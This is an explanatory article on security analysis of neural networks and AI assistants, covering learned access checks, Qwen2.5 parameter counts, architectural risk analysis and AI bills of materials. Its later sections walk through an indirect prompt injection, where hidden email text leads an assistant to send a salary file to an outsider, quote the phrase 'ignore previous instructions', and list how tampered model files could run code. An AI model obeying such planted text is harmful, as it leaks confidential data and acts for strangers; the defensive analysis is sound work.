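# Why large neural networks are hard to analyse for security flaws, and where an analysis can begin

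## How security analysis of code works, and what changes when the program is learned

Security analysis is the search for flaws that would let someone make a computer system do something its owner did not intend, such as show one customer another customer's file. For most of the history of computing, analysts have searched source code, the instructions that programmers write for a computer to carry out. They read the code, trace data through it, run it on unusual inputs and occasionally prove mathematically that it obeys a rule.

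A neural network is a program, but nobody writes out its behaviour. Its developers choose the arithmetic it performs and set starting values for the numbers involved, which are called parameters or weights. An automatic procedure then adjusts these numbers until the network's output fits a large set of examples. The large language models behind chat assistants have billions of parameters. Organisations now give such models access to private documents or authority to send messages and run commands, so a flaw in the parameters can do the same damage as a flaw in code.

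### What an analyst uses in ordinary code

Suppose a document store has one rule: only a document's owner or an administrator may read it. A programmer implements the rule in two lines of code.

```
if user.id == document.owner or user.is_admin:
    return document.text
```

The owner's sentence is a specification, a precise statement of what the program must and must not do. Without it, an analyst could not call these lines right or wrong, because another store might properly let a whole department read everything. The analyst can compare the code with the specification and look for differences.

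The names also help, because `document.owner` and `user.is_admin` refer to things a person can identify. The check is separate from the code that draws the page or runs the search box, so an analyst can test its two lines on their own and examine the rest of the program later.

Next, the analyst checks where the values come from. Suppose she traces `user.is_admin` backwards and finds that the server copies it from a cookie, a small record in the user's own browser. Users can edit their cookies, so any of them can become an administrator by changing one word, even though the two lines match the rule. Code reviewers routinely trace a value from a place that outsiders control to a place where the program uses it to make a decision. They can do this because each step of the route is written in the code.

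The analyst can now identify the line that reads the cookie as the faulty one. A programmer replaces it with a lookup in the server's own table of accounts, reruns the tests, and has good reason to expect that the search box still behaves as before.

### The same check, learned from examples

Suppose the owner replaces the two lines with a learned check. The owner supplies a log of past requests, each marked as allowed or refused, instead of having someone translate the rule. Each request is described by three numbers, each 0 or 1, that record whether the user owns the document, whether the user is an administrator, and whether the request came from the office network. The check multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results.

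```
score = w1 × owner + w2 × admin + w3 × office
```

The document opens if the score is above 0.5. Training sets the weights, and inference uses those weights, unchanged, to compute a score for a new request.

In this example, the log contains three kinds of request in equal numbers: owners at the office (allowed), administrators at the office (allowed) and strangers outside it (refused). Training begins with all three weights at zero. The error on each request is the square of the gap between the score and the right answer, which is 1 for allowed and 0 for refused. Training averages this error over the log. Calculus then gives the slope of the average error for each weight, or how fast the error would change if that weight rose a little. Together, the slopes form the gradient. Gradient descent moves every weight a short way against its slope, calculates the new slopes, and repeats. If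 each move is 0.3 times the slope, the weights change as follows.

| Step | w1 (owner) | w2 (admin) | w3 (office) | Average error | A stranger at the office |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.667 | refused (score 0) |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.107 | refused (0.40) |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.017 | admitted (0.56) |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.003 | admitted (0.62) |
| Limit | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0 | admitted (0.67) |

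After one step, the check decides every request in the log correctly and keeps out a stranger who sits down at an office computer. The second step cuts the average error to about a sixth but lets the stranger in. Both kinds of allowed request came from the office, so the office weight rose twice as fast as the other two, and the log contained no stranger at the office whose refusal would have kept it down. The finished check also turns away an owner who works from home, with a score of 0.33, which is a nuisance rather than a breach.

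"Heuristically learned" means that a search selected the weights because they lower the average error on examples. The search includes no security rule. The log fits the owner's rule and the rule that anybody at the office may read anything equally well.

With only three weights, an analyst can still fix the program by hand. Setting them to 1, 1 and 0 reproduces the owner's rule exactly, which the analyst can confirm by trying all eight possible requests. But there was no faulty line to find. The office weight is too large only relative to the threshold and the other two weights, and the flaw arose because a row was missing from the log.

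### Layers, and a network that resists reading

Real networks arrange many such sums in layers. A layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a table of weights, adds a list of parameters called biases, and passes each result through a simple fixed function. The output of one layer is the input of the next. A common fixed function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The intermediate numbers a network computes for a particular input are called its activations.

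Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes, puts two tiny networks side by side. Both take two numbers and return one, and both have the same shape, with 13 parameters apiece. In the first the parameters are all 1, −1 or 0, and a little algebra shows that it returns the larger of its two inputs. The second has less tidy values:

```
0.24 × ReLU( 0.33a + 0.20b)
+ 0.84 × ReLU(−0.10a + 1.13b)
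+ 0.97 × ReLU( 1.03a − 1.03b) + 0.07
```

It is much less clear what this network computes, as Bollig remarks. It returns 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93, each within 2 per cent of the larger number. For −5 and −3, however, it returns 0.07 instead of −3, because all three sums in brackets are negative and ReLU turns each of them into zero. A reader who tested only the first three pairs could wrongly conclude that this network also picks the larger number. That guess fails for a whole region of inputs, and nothing about the 13 values makes the region stand out.

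Language models learn in the same way from a different task. The model reads a stretch of text and assigns to every token, a word or piece of a word, a probability of coming next. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually followed, averaged over the training text. If θ stands for all the parameters together and η for the step size, one training step is

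```
θ  ←  θ − η × (gradient of the average error at θ)
```

with the gradient estimated from a small batch of text at a time. Developers usually continue with other kinds of training. On the page for one of its base models, Qwen, the model team of the Chinese company Alibaba, advises against using the model for conversation as it stands and suggests more training first, for instance on human feedback. Such training can include examples in which the right answer is a refusal. That brings security into the search, but as more examples that count towards an average. It does not impose a condition that every output must meet.

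### Counting the parameters of a real model

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the language model in the running example, is open-weight, which means anyone can download its parameters. People wrote very little of the download. The configuration file, which sets the shape of the network, is listed at 663 bytes. The program that carries out the arithmetic is part of a public software library.

The configuration is enough to count the parameters. Qwen's settings give 28 layers, a vocabulary of 152,064 and a width of 3,584, which means the network represents each token as a list of 3,584 numbers. Every layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, using lists called queries, keys and values. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on each token's list separately and temporarily widens it to 18,944 numbers. To save memory, the model has 28 sets of queries, or heads, but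 only 4 sets of keys and values. *Reviser* (2026), a paper on a text-editing model, calculates the size of one head as 3,584 / 28 = 128, which makes the keys and the values each 4 × 128 = 512 numbers wide.

| Part | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Attention: queries and output | 2 × 3,584 × 3,584 | 25,690,112 |
| Attention: keys and values | 2 × 3,584 × 512 | 3,670,016 |
| MLP: three tables | 3 × 3,584 × 18,944 | 203,685,888 |
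| Biases and scaling factors | 3,584 + 2 × 512 + 2 × 3,584 | 11,776 |
| One layer | sum of the above | 233,057,792 |
| All layers | 28 × 233,057,792 | 6,525,618,176 |
| Token tables, input and output | 2 × 152,064 × 3,584 | 1,089,994,752 |
| Final scaling factors | 3,584 | 3,584 |
| Whole model | | 7,615,616,512 |

The total matches the 7.61 billion parameters that Qwen reports for the base model of the same shape, of which 6.53 billion are outside the token tables. At 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, the file is 15.2 GB. Reading one parameter per second without a break would take a person 241 years.

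Some of these numbers have no function for any text. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) lists 151,643 regular tokens and 22 control tokens, which leaves 399 rows in each token table that stand for no token. The *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024), which covers the preceding generation, attributes the surplus to the needs of training on many machines. An analyst can explain those rows because someone chose the table size and recorded the reason, but no such record exists for the values that training produced.

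The whole model runs once for each new token. It looks up the list for each token of the text so far, passes the lists through the 28 layers, and produces a score for every entry in the vocabulary. The surrounding program uses those scores to pick a token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. Each new token takes roughly 7 billion multiplications and uses almost every parameter outside the input table. In the document store, the code for the search box doesn't run during the access check, so an analyst studying the check can ignore it. An analyst can also trace the flow of data through a model of this kind, but the trace leads through nearly all of it, so it doesn't narrow the analysis in the same way.

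### Ordinary code is hard too

Even so, analysts do not have ordinary software under control. One limit on their work is a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It applies to any property of what a program does, rather than how its text looks, that some programs have and others lack. No general procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has such a property.

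No tool can always decide correctly whether a program ever hands a document to a stranger. Suppose such a tool existed. For any program P, we could build a new program that runs P in isolation and then hands a document to a stranger. The new program leaks the document exactly when P stops, so we could use the tool to decide whether any given program stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that for every program.

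Rice's theorem rules out a perfect tool for all programs. It still allows proofs about particular programs, and tools that sometimes give up or raise false alarms. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London who spent twelve years mainly on such methods, describes their limitations. The theorem does not apply to systems with a finite number of states, but the number of states typically grows exponentially with the number of components, so checking them all soon becomes impractical. Tools that discard detail to keep the problem small report flaws that do not exist.

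Proofs by hand are possible but laborious. The usual example is seL4, a kernel (the innermost part of an operating system) whose developers proved that its code does what its specification requires. Donaldson reports that the kernel has 8,700 lines of C and its proof about 165,000 lines, or 19 for each line of C, within a development of some 200,000 lines. When the team added one new feature to the kernel, updating the proof took about a person-year.

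Ordinary software doesn't always come with a rule as clear as the store owner's either. In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) argue that nobody can write a single specification of "security", because it depends so much on context. Security engineers instead use a threat model, which records what a system should guarantee, against which attackers and under what conditions, and what it does not protect against. Hall, Mundahl and Park think AI needs threat models too. On their account, an incomplete specification is normal in both fields.

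Most bugs are found by testing rather than by proof. Donaldson himself moved to fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of random inputs. He did so because it found real bugs in industrial software of millions of lines, which developers then confirmed and fixed. Like all testing, fuzzing cannot guarantee that no bugs remain.

AI systems have recently made both kinds of work easier. In the August 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the American defence research agency DARPA, automated systems searched widely used open-source software in which the organisers had planted flaws. By DARPA's count, the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43, and they found 18 others that nobody had planted. Donaldson reports that AI help with proofs improved sharply with the leading models of late 2025. With that help he completed a sizeable proof in Lean, a language for machine-checked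 mathematics that he had never used before. He now works on a project that uses AI to build verified software, including the software that serves language models to users.

These successes all depend on being able to confirm the result without relying on the AI system. A crash demonstrates a memory error no matter who found the input that causes it, and a conventional program can check a proof line by line no matter who wrote it. A test is useful only if there is a way to tell a right result from a wrong one, a requirement software testers call the oracle problem. For one large class of flaws in code, a crash is enough to show that something went wrong. But a language model that gives away a secret does not crash. It produces a list of scores as it does for any other output, and an analyst has to decide separately whether the resulting text was a breach.

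### What is easier with a network

In some respects a network is easier to analyse than an ordinary program. Anyone who has the file has every parameter. The arithmetic consists of multiplications, additions and a few fixed functions, and the configuration fixes their order. A single pass always ends, so the obstacle behind Rice's theorem does not arise for that pass, and a computer could in principle answer many questions about it. In practice the search can take impossibly long, since even simple questions about ReLU networks are NP-complete, and no known method solves NP-complete problems quickly in every case. The obstacle also returns when a program calls the model repeatedly, stores its output and runs commands based on that output, because the whole system is then a general program.

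Gradients are a more practical advantage. The calculus used to adjust a network's weights during training can also, with the weights held fixed, give the slope of an output with respect to each input. In the learned access check, these slopes are the weights themselves, 0.33, 0.33 and 0.67. They show an analyst who wants to get in as a stranger that the office network is the input to try. The hand-written check offers no such guidance, because `user.id == document.owner` fails in the same way for a near miss and a wild guess. Slopes are harder to use with text, because a token cannot be changed by a small amount, but they can still rank the replacements worth trying.

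Attackers can do all this too. *Machine learning principles*, guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), uses the term "open box" for cases where an attacker knows a model's architecture, weights and biases, and warns that this knowledge makes for better attacks. With an open-weight model, everyone has this knowledge. Even when a design is secret, security shouldn't depend on that secrecy, a principle that Hall and colleagues trace to the nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs. The defender of a published model therefore has to find the attacks its weights allow before somebody else does.

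### Understanding a component

The NCSC, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, explained why machine learning makes security analysis difficult when it issued its first guidance on the subject, *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022). Its data science research lead, named only as Kate S, said that "software security relies on understanding how a component or system works". That understanding lets an owner look for vulnerabilities, assess them, and then reduce or accept the risk. She said this is hard with machine learning because the point of using it is to let a system work out for itself how to get information from data. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Releases New AI Security Guidance* quotes her as adding that it is often difficult, and sometimes impossible, to understand fully why a model does what it does. She gave this as the reason machine-learning components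 had received less scrutiny than other software.

The statement goes a little too far as a description of all security work, since fuzzing finds bugs in programs that the tester has never read. But once a bug is found, somebody has to understand the component to work out how far the bug reaches, whether a change removes it, and what else the change affects. The current NCSC principles give more specific reasons to understand a model. An owner who does can notice anomalous behaviour, better predict how the model will react to inputs unlike its training data, and see where other software must restrain its output. The guidance therefore recommends starting with simple, interpretable models and choosing a neural network only when the project requires one. That advice is sound for sorting invoices, but it does not help an organisation that needs fluent text, which no simple model can produce.

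### Three sources of difficulty

Analysing a large network involves three difficulties that have different remedies. People often group them under the term "black box", which fits models that outsiders can only query but is a poor description of a network whose 7.6 billion parameters are all on the analyst's own disk.

Size is the obvious difficulty. The learned access check had eight possible inputs, so an analyst could try them all. Ten tokens make only a short sentence, but ten regular tokens from the Qwen2.5 vocabulary can form about 6 × 10⁵¹ different inputs. Size makes complete testing impossible and proof computationally demanding. But faster machines and better algorithms help up to a point, and analysts already deal with programs of millions of lines by taking them one part at a time.

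A separate problem is the lack of a specification, which more computing power cannot supply. Bollig points out that defining exactly when a picture classifier is correct would require a mathematical description of which pictures show a dog, and anybody who could write one would probably not need the network. Some narrower requirements can be stated precisely, for instance that a small change to a picture must not alter the answer. For an assistant that handles private documents, "never reveal confidential information" would be clear enough to an employee, but it does not define a set of forbidden token sequences that a tool could check. A network of any size can have this problem, though even a very large one may not if its task is narrow enough to define.

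The last difficulty is that behaviour is spread over many parameters. One answer depends on billions of them, and each also contributes to answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers have evidence that networks even represent more concepts than they have neurons, which is called superposition. Bollig's second network has only 13 parameters and a purpose that can be stated in five words, yet its failure on negative numbers cannot be traced to any single value. In a large model, an analyst who has found a bad output cannot point to the place that produced it, and a developer who changes parameters to prevent it cannot assume that the rest of the model's behaviour stays the same.

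## Mapping the system: its parts, their makers and what each part trusts

An analyst can begin work on an AI system without reading the model's parameters. She can first map the system's parts, who made each one, what information moves between them, and which of those movements an outsider can influence. Security engineers do the same for ordinary software. The model's size does not make this step harder, because the map shows the whole network as one box.

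### The example system

The running example is an assistant for the staff of a medium-sized company. The company and the assistant are invented, but the base model is real.

The system's central part is a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that a small outside business, the tuning firm, has modified. The firm first fine-tuned the model, which means it continued the training on a smaller set of data, here business correspondence. It then compressed the model by storing each parameter in about 4 bits instead of 16, which shrank the file from 15.2 GB to roughly 4 GB and slightly changed most parameters through rounding. The firm put the file on a public model-sharing site, and the company downloaded it.

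Employees type questions to the assistant. It can search the company's internal documents, read incoming email, and send email from a company address without waiting for anyone's approval.

### Parts and makers

The analyst starts by listing the system's parts. For each one, she records who made it and how much of it the company can inspect.

| Part | Maker | What the company can inspect |
|---|---|---|
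| Base model | Qwen | The parameters and a technical report |
| Fine-tuned, compressed copy | The tuning firm | The parameters and a short description |
| Fine-tuning data | The tuning firm | Nothing |
| Library that runs the model | An open-source project | The source code |
| Application that builds prompts, runs searches and sends email | The company | The source code |
| Internal documents | Employees | Everything |
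| Incoming email | Anyone with an email address | Everything, once it arrives |
| Server and its processors | A cloud provider | Very little |

The company wrote one of these eight parts. Apart from its employees' documents, the rest came from outsiders, several of whom depend on others. The tuning firm, for example, depends on Qwen and on whoever wrote the business correspondence.

### Flows and boundaries

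Next, the analyst draws the routes that data takes. One route produced the model and another runs each time an employee asks a question.

```
Making the model
  training text -> Qwen -> tuning firm -> sharing site -> company server

Answering a question
  question  --+
  documents --+--> application -> model -> application -> employee's screen
  email     --+                                       -> mail server -> anyone
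```

She then marks the trust boundaries, the places where data or control passes between parts that the owner trusts to different degrees. At each boundary she asks who could change what crosses it, and what they could achieve by doing so.

The model file crosses a boundary when the company downloads it. Someone who took over the tuning firm's account could alter any parameter or, with some file formats, add code that runs when the server loads the file. The same could have happened one step earlier, when the model passed from Qwen to the tuning firm, a transfer the company took no part in. The software library also crosses a boundary with every update.

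Each incoming email crosses one too. A stranger controls all of its text, including any white text on a white background, as well as its attachments and the displayed sender name. Any employee can edit a shared internal page, and so can anyone who has stolen an employee's password. The document store can also contain text written by outsiders, such as a supplier's brochure that an employee has saved there.

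The boundary between the model and the application is easy to overlook because both run on the company's server. The model's reply depends on all the text in the prompt, and the application acts on some replies. A person who can change an email can therefore change what the application receives from the model.

Once the boundaries are on the map, the analyst can ask which of them an attacker would find easiest to cross. Dark Reading's *Researchers Map AI Threat Landscape, Risks* (2024) quotes Daryan Dehghanpisheh, president of the security company Protect AI, who thinks that most attackers have easier options than attacking a model. They can look up a company's AI engineers on LinkedIn and then impersonate someone those engineers trust. This is a good reason to protect the staff's accounts before worrying about subtle changes to parameters. It carries less weight for the email boundary of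 the example system, where an attacker can target either the assistant or an employee with a single message.

### Architectural risk analysis

The value of such a map depends on the questions the analyst thinks to ask. The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML), a small research group in Virginia co-founded by the software-security author Gary McGraw, has published long lists of such questions. It uses architectural risk analysis, which examines a system's design for risks that no single line of code contains. In Dark Reading's *Expert Insights*, McGraw recommends starting with this analysis, before code review, for machine learning. Adam Shostack, a specialist in threat modelling, discusses BIML's work as a threat model in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Threat Model Thursday* and sees little value in arguing over the terms.

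In the 1990s the software industry mostly handled security by finding individual bugs, fixing them and waiting for more, a routine known as "penetrate and patch". McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues (2020), in *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems*, saw the same routine starting again with attacks on machine learning, so they proposed a generic model of nine components, some of them processes and some things, and collected 78 risks. To show how the model fits a real system, they applied it to Google's neural translation system. The table compares their account of the translator with the example assistant.

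| Component | Google's translator | The example assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Raw data in the world | Wikipedia, news sites and Google's internal data | Qwen's training text; the tuning firm's correspondence |
| 2. Dataset assembly | Sentences paired across two languages, words split into pieces | Choices that Qwen and the tuning firm made |
| 3. Datasets | A training set and a test set | Not part of the download |
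| 4. Learning algorithm | An encoder and a decoder network linked by attention | Next-token training, then fine-tuning |
| 5. Evaluation | BLEU, a standard score for machine translations | Qwen's published results; the tuning firm's tests, if it ran any |
| 6. Inputs | Sentences in the source language | Questions, documents and email |
| 7. Model | Millions of learned parameters | 7.6 billion learned parameters, compressed |
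| 8. Inference algorithm | The service behind Google Translate | The public library and the company's application |
| 9. Outputs | Sentences in the target language | Answers, and requests to search or to send email |

The analyst then checks whether the risks that BIML lists for each component apply. One risk of raw data is "looping", in which a model's output later returns to it as input. McGraw and colleagues repeat a rumour that Google trained its translator on web pages that the translator had produced. The example assistant could have a similar problem without any further training. If employees save its email summaries in the document store, it will find them in later searches, and a false statement from a stranger's email will then look like part of a company document.

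Two other risks on the list apply directly to the example. One is the "transfer learning attack", in which somebody compromises a base model and the flaw survives in the versions that others fine-tune from it. The other is the risk to "output integrity", where an attacker changes the model's output on its way to the outside world.

McGraw and colleagues divide their top ten risks into those that an attacker creates on purpose and those that well-meaning engineers build in by mistake. They also consider data the most important thing to secure, ahead of the algorithm. The learned access check supports both points, since nobody attacked it and its flaw came from a row missing from the log.

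The method yields a list of questions but can't show how likely any of the risks is in a particular system. Its map of nine components also stops at the outputs. That is enough for a machine translator, which outputs a sentence for somebody to read. For an assistant that can send email, the analyst also has to map the action that each output can cause.

### The vendor's black box

BIML repeated the exercise for large language models in January 2024 and reported 81 risks, partly adapted from the earlier 78. According to Dark Reading, BIML tied 23 of the 81 directly to what it calls the black box.

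Decipher's *Q&A* with McGraw explains the term. When his group adapted the nine-component model to language models, four of the components were inside a box that only the vendor can open. The vendor had already chosen the training data, how to divide them and how to judge when training was finished. A customer who buys or rents the model takes on the risks of those decisions without seeing what was decided.

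A model can remain a black box in this sense even when anyone can download its parameters, because the download reveals component 7 but not the decisions that led to it. TechTarget's *Security, bias risks inherent in GenAI black box models* reports McGraw's view that the risks are present in open and closed models, large and small, and that an organisation does not remove them by training a foundation model a little further. The company in the example has two black boxes to deal with, because the tuning firm made its own choices about data and testing in addition to Qwen's.

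BIML concludes that governments should regulate the companies that make foundation models. Customers cannot defend themselves against risks in a part they cannot examine, so rules that cover only the use of a model fall on people who lack the means to fix it. In its 2024 report, quoted in Dark Reading, BIML calls it "folly" to control use without controlling design. Its press release, published in Journal of Cyber Policy's *Machine Learning Think Tank Warns of Serious Risks With Large Language Models*, is more moderate, putting foundation models first and their downstream use second. In Decipher's *For AI Risk, 'The Real Answer Has to be Regulation'*, McGraw says he wants vendors to list exactly what they took from the internet for training. In an interview with Rik Farrow for the computing association USENIX, he compared such a list to the label on a can of food.

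The argument is strong for training data. The company could test the assistant for years and never reconstruct the list of what went into it, whereas Qwen and the tuning firm could write down what they know. The argument is weaker for risks that come from how a customer connects a model to other things. The company, not Qwen, gave the assistant a mailbox, and a complete label on the model would not make that choice safer.

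When Farrow suggested that labelling the data wouldn't help, McGraw answered that it would give some idea of "what the machine became" but would not explain how the machine works. He also considers the datasets too big to check, so a vendor could publish an honest label without knowing what is in the data.

Government agencies have since designed a voluntary label of this kind. BIML's view of the field has improved little. BIML's *No Security Meter for AI* (2026) compares AI security today with software security in 1998, when the industry concentrated on one type of bug and on hiring people to break in. It also warns against relying on test scores, citing Berkeley research that found eight prominent benchmarks for AI agents could be exploited for near-perfect scores without completing a single task. If that is right, a buyer comparing two assistants cannot rely on a security score instead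 of mapping them.

### A bill of materials for the assistant

NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, joint government guidance from March 2026, divides the AI supply chain into six components: training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services. It includes questions about these components that a buyer can ask a supplier. Australia released the guidance with agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

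The company can ask the tuning firm several of these questions without rewording them, including where the training data came from, how the firm knows that nobody tampered with the data, and how a customer can verify that the saved model is not compromised. The company has to find out for itself whether the open-source library brings in known vulnerabilities, and it has to ask the cloud provider about the server. If a supplier can't answer, the analyst can mark that part of the map as unverified.

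Under the guidance, organisations should also require and maintain a bill of materials for their AI systems. A software bill of materials, or SBOM, is a structured list of the components in a piece of software. It is mainly useful after delivery, when somebody reports a flaw in one version of a library and the owner can check within minutes whether any of their systems contain that version.

In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, made up of the seven countries' cybersecurity agencies, worked with the European Commission to publish a set of minimum elements for an SBOM for AI, which supplement the ordinary SBOM. The 50 elements are grouped into seven clusters. None is mandatory, although the group notes that some countries may require certain elements under other rules. A short version for the example system could look like the one below, in which only the entries that describe the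 base model are real.

| Cluster | Entries for the example |
|---|---|
| Metadata (about the list itself) | Author: the company. Version: 1. Generated: after build |
| System level properties | Components: model, application, document search, mail connection. Data flow: email and documents to application, to model, to application, to mail server |
| Models | Predecessor: Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Producers: Qwen; the tuning firm. Parameters: 7.6 billion. Hash of the file: recorded. Fine-tuning method: unknown |
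| Datasets | Fine-tuning data: "business correspondence". Origin: unknown. Hash: unknown. Personal data: unknown |
| Infrastructure | Library, drivers and operating system, each with its version. Hardware list: none from the provider |
| Security properties | Controls: staff login, malware filter on email. Known vulnerabilities of this model copy: no database found |
| Key performance indicators | Uptime: recorded. Resistance to manipulation: not measured |

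The company can use the entries marked "unknown" to decide what to ask the tuning firm before signing a contract. A firm that can't say where its data came from may not be the right supplier. If someone later discovers that a collection of correspondence contained planted examples, the company will at least know that it can't rule out that its model was trained on them.

The data-flow entry records that email can reach the model and that the model's output can reach the mail server, which is enough for an attentive reader to see the danger. The working group also considered a separate element for how much a system may decide on its own, which would have flagged an assistant that sends email without approval. It left this element out because countries may deal with the matter differently.

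But an analyst could fill in all 50 elements and still be unable to predict what the assistant will do with a given message. For example, the models cluster includes a hash, a short string that a standard calculation produces from a file. Changing a single bit of the file produces a different hash, so the company can use it to check that the file on its server is the one it approved. But the company can't tell from the hash whether somebody planted a backdoor or altered a parameter that affects nothing, or whether the approved file was safe in the first place.

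Some elements do concern behaviour, such as known limitations in the models cluster and measures of robustness in the performance cluster. These come from tests, so they are only as reliable as the tests. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group cautions that an SBOM for AI is not sufficient on its own and needs links to tools such as vulnerability scanners. A scanner can compare a library's name and version with a public database of flaws, but there may be no version to look up for the assistant's most important flaw, because all current language models share it.

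### One hostile email

Suppose that an outsider wants the company's salary plans. He sends a message that looks like a reminder about an unpaid invoice. Below the signature, in white letters, he adds a sentence asking whoever processes the message to find the file on next year's salaries and send it to his address. Later that day an employee asks the assistant to summarise the morning's email. With the searches left out, the application does roughly this:

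```
prompt = company_rules + question + documents + email_text
reply  = model(prompt)
if reply.asks_to_send:
    send_email(reply.recipient, reply.body)
```

The message could then pass through the system as follows.

1. The mail server accepts it, as it accepts mail from any sender. The malware filter finds nothing, because the message contains only words.
2. The application extracts the text of the email. The white sentence loses its colour and becomes ordinary text like the rest.
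3. The application joins the company's rules, the employee's question and the email into one prompt, and the model receives it as one sequence of tokens.
4. The model produces a request to search the documents for salaries. The application runs the search, which succeeds because the assistant has access to the files, and adds the result to the prompt.
5. The model produces a request to send that text to the outsider's address.
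6. The application passes the request to the mail server, which sends the message because it comes from an authorised company account.

The outsider was allowed only to email the company, but he now has a confidential document. The model file was exactly the one the tuning firm published, the server was intact, and the application ran as it was written. The map shows that if the model produced the requests in steps 4 and 5, nothing else in the system would stop the outsider. We can't tell from the map whether this particular model would produce them, because that depends on its training and on the wording of the email.

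This is a prompt injection, a term that dates from 2022. Security engineers call it indirect because the attacker never used the assistant himself. An injection can do damage even if the assistant cannot send email. In the NCSC's example, a job applicant hides a sentence in a CV that tells a recruiter's model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate.

### Why tracing data stops at the model

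Taint analysis tools automate the kind of search that led the analyst from `user.is_admin` back to an editable cookie. They mark all data from outsiders as tainted and follow it through the program. Anything the program computes from tainted data also becomes tainted, and the tools report any tainted data that reaches a sensitive operation before the program has made it safe.

SQL injection is the classic flaw that it finds. SQL is the language in which programs send queries to databases. Suppose the document store looks up a user's files by pasting the name that the user typed into a query:

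```
query = "SELECT text FROM documents WHERE owner = '" + name + "'"
```

A user who types `x' OR 'a'='a` as a name changes the query. The database now returns every document, because the condition `'a'='a'` is always true. A taint tool reports the line where user input flows into the query. To fix it, the programmer writes a parameterised query, `WHERE owner = ?`, and sends the name separately. The database works out the structure of the query before it reads the name, so it searches for an owner whose name is the entire input. The taint tool can treat the input as safe at that point, because the database guarantees the separation for every possible name.

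If the analyst runs the same tool on the assistant, it marks the email text as tainted, and then the prompt that contains it. She has to tell the tool whether to treat the model's reply as tainted too. If she does, every reply that follows an email is tainted, and the tool raises the same alarm for a harmless answer to a customer as for the theft of the salary file. If she assumes that the model cleans its input, the tool reports nothing and misses the attack. No other setting would be accurate, because the model has no equivalent of the question mark in the parameterised query.

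The difference is visible in what each system accepts as input.

```
database:  result = run(query, values)
model:     scores = f(token 1, token 2, ..., token n)
```

The database receives instructions and data separately and handles them by different rules, whereas the model receives both in one sequence. In Qwen's model, the token "send" starts out as the same row of the token table whether it appears in the company's rules or in a stranger's email, and both passages feed into the scores for the next token.

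In December 2025 the NCSC published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, its technical director for platforms research. He thinks many experienced security professionals misunderstand prompt injection because it resembles SQL injection, a problem they have already solved. A language model, he writes, does not distinguish data from instructions and only ever predicts the next token. He therefore considers it very possible that nothing will ever eliminate prompt injection the way parameterised queries eliminate SQL injection.

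Developers do try to teach models the difference between instructions and data. Special control tokens can mark where the company's rules end and other text begins, and an application can keep an outsider from inserting those tokens in an email. Developers also train models to give the rules priority, and some put a detector in front of the model. David C welcomes measures that make an attack harder, but he says these approaches impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not have one. He is particularly wary of filters that block known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", since an attacker can always reword them.

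He is arguing about guarantees and gives no figure for how often attacks succeed. A well-trained model might refuse nearly every injection, but an attacker can choose the wording and send another email tomorrow. A parameterised query stops every attempt to inject SQL through its parameters, including new ones.

The rule for SQL is also easier to state, because no customer's name should ever act as a command to the database. A useful email assistant, however, has to respond to requests in email. If a customer writes "please send me the opening hours", the employee may well want the assistant to do so. The outsider's request for the salary file has the same grammatical form, and the owner objects to it because of who is asking and for what. Even if the system separated instructions from data perfectly, the company would still have to specify which requests from which people the assistant may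 carry out.

David C suggests treating the model as a "confused deputy", an established term for a privileged part of a system that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy by making it check whom it is acting for. He calls language models inherently confusable, because nothing in a reply reliably shows whose words led to it. The most useful design rule he mentions, from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model's privileges should drop to those of a given party while it processes that party's text.

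To apply the rule to her map, the analyst draws a trust boundary around the model and gives each reply the trust level of the least trusted text in its prompt. If the prompt contains a stranger's email and the reply contains a request to send the salary file, the application should treat that request as if the stranger had typed it into a form on the company's website.

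## Checking the model files and the software that runs them

Much of an AI system consists of ordinary files and programs, which an analyst can check with established software security tools. Before anyone uses the system, she can compare a file with the one its publisher released, look up a library's version in a list of known flaws, and refuse to run unnecessary code.

### What a downloaded model contains

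A downloaded model is a folder of files. Qwen's folder for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct holds the parameters in four large files and also contains several small text files. The tuning firm's folder is similar but has two extra files of a kind often found on sharing sites.

| File in the tuning firm's folder | What it does | What an altered copy could do |
|---|---|---|
| `model.safetensors` | Stores the parameters, about 4 GB | Change any answer |
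| `config.json` | Sets the shape of the network and names its design | Make the library build a different network, or refer it to extra code |
| `tokenizer.json` | Converts text into token numbers and back | Make the model read or write different words |
| `chat_template.jinja` | Arranges rules, questions and documents into one prompt | Add text to every prompt |
| `pytorch_model.bin` | Stores an older copy of the parameters in the pickle format | Run a program on the server |
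| `modeling_custom.py` | Contains Python code for the network | Run a program on the server |

The tokenizer matters because the model handles only numbers. If somebody swapped the numbers for two words in the tokenizer's table, the model would receive one word whenever a user typed the other, even though its parameters had not changed.

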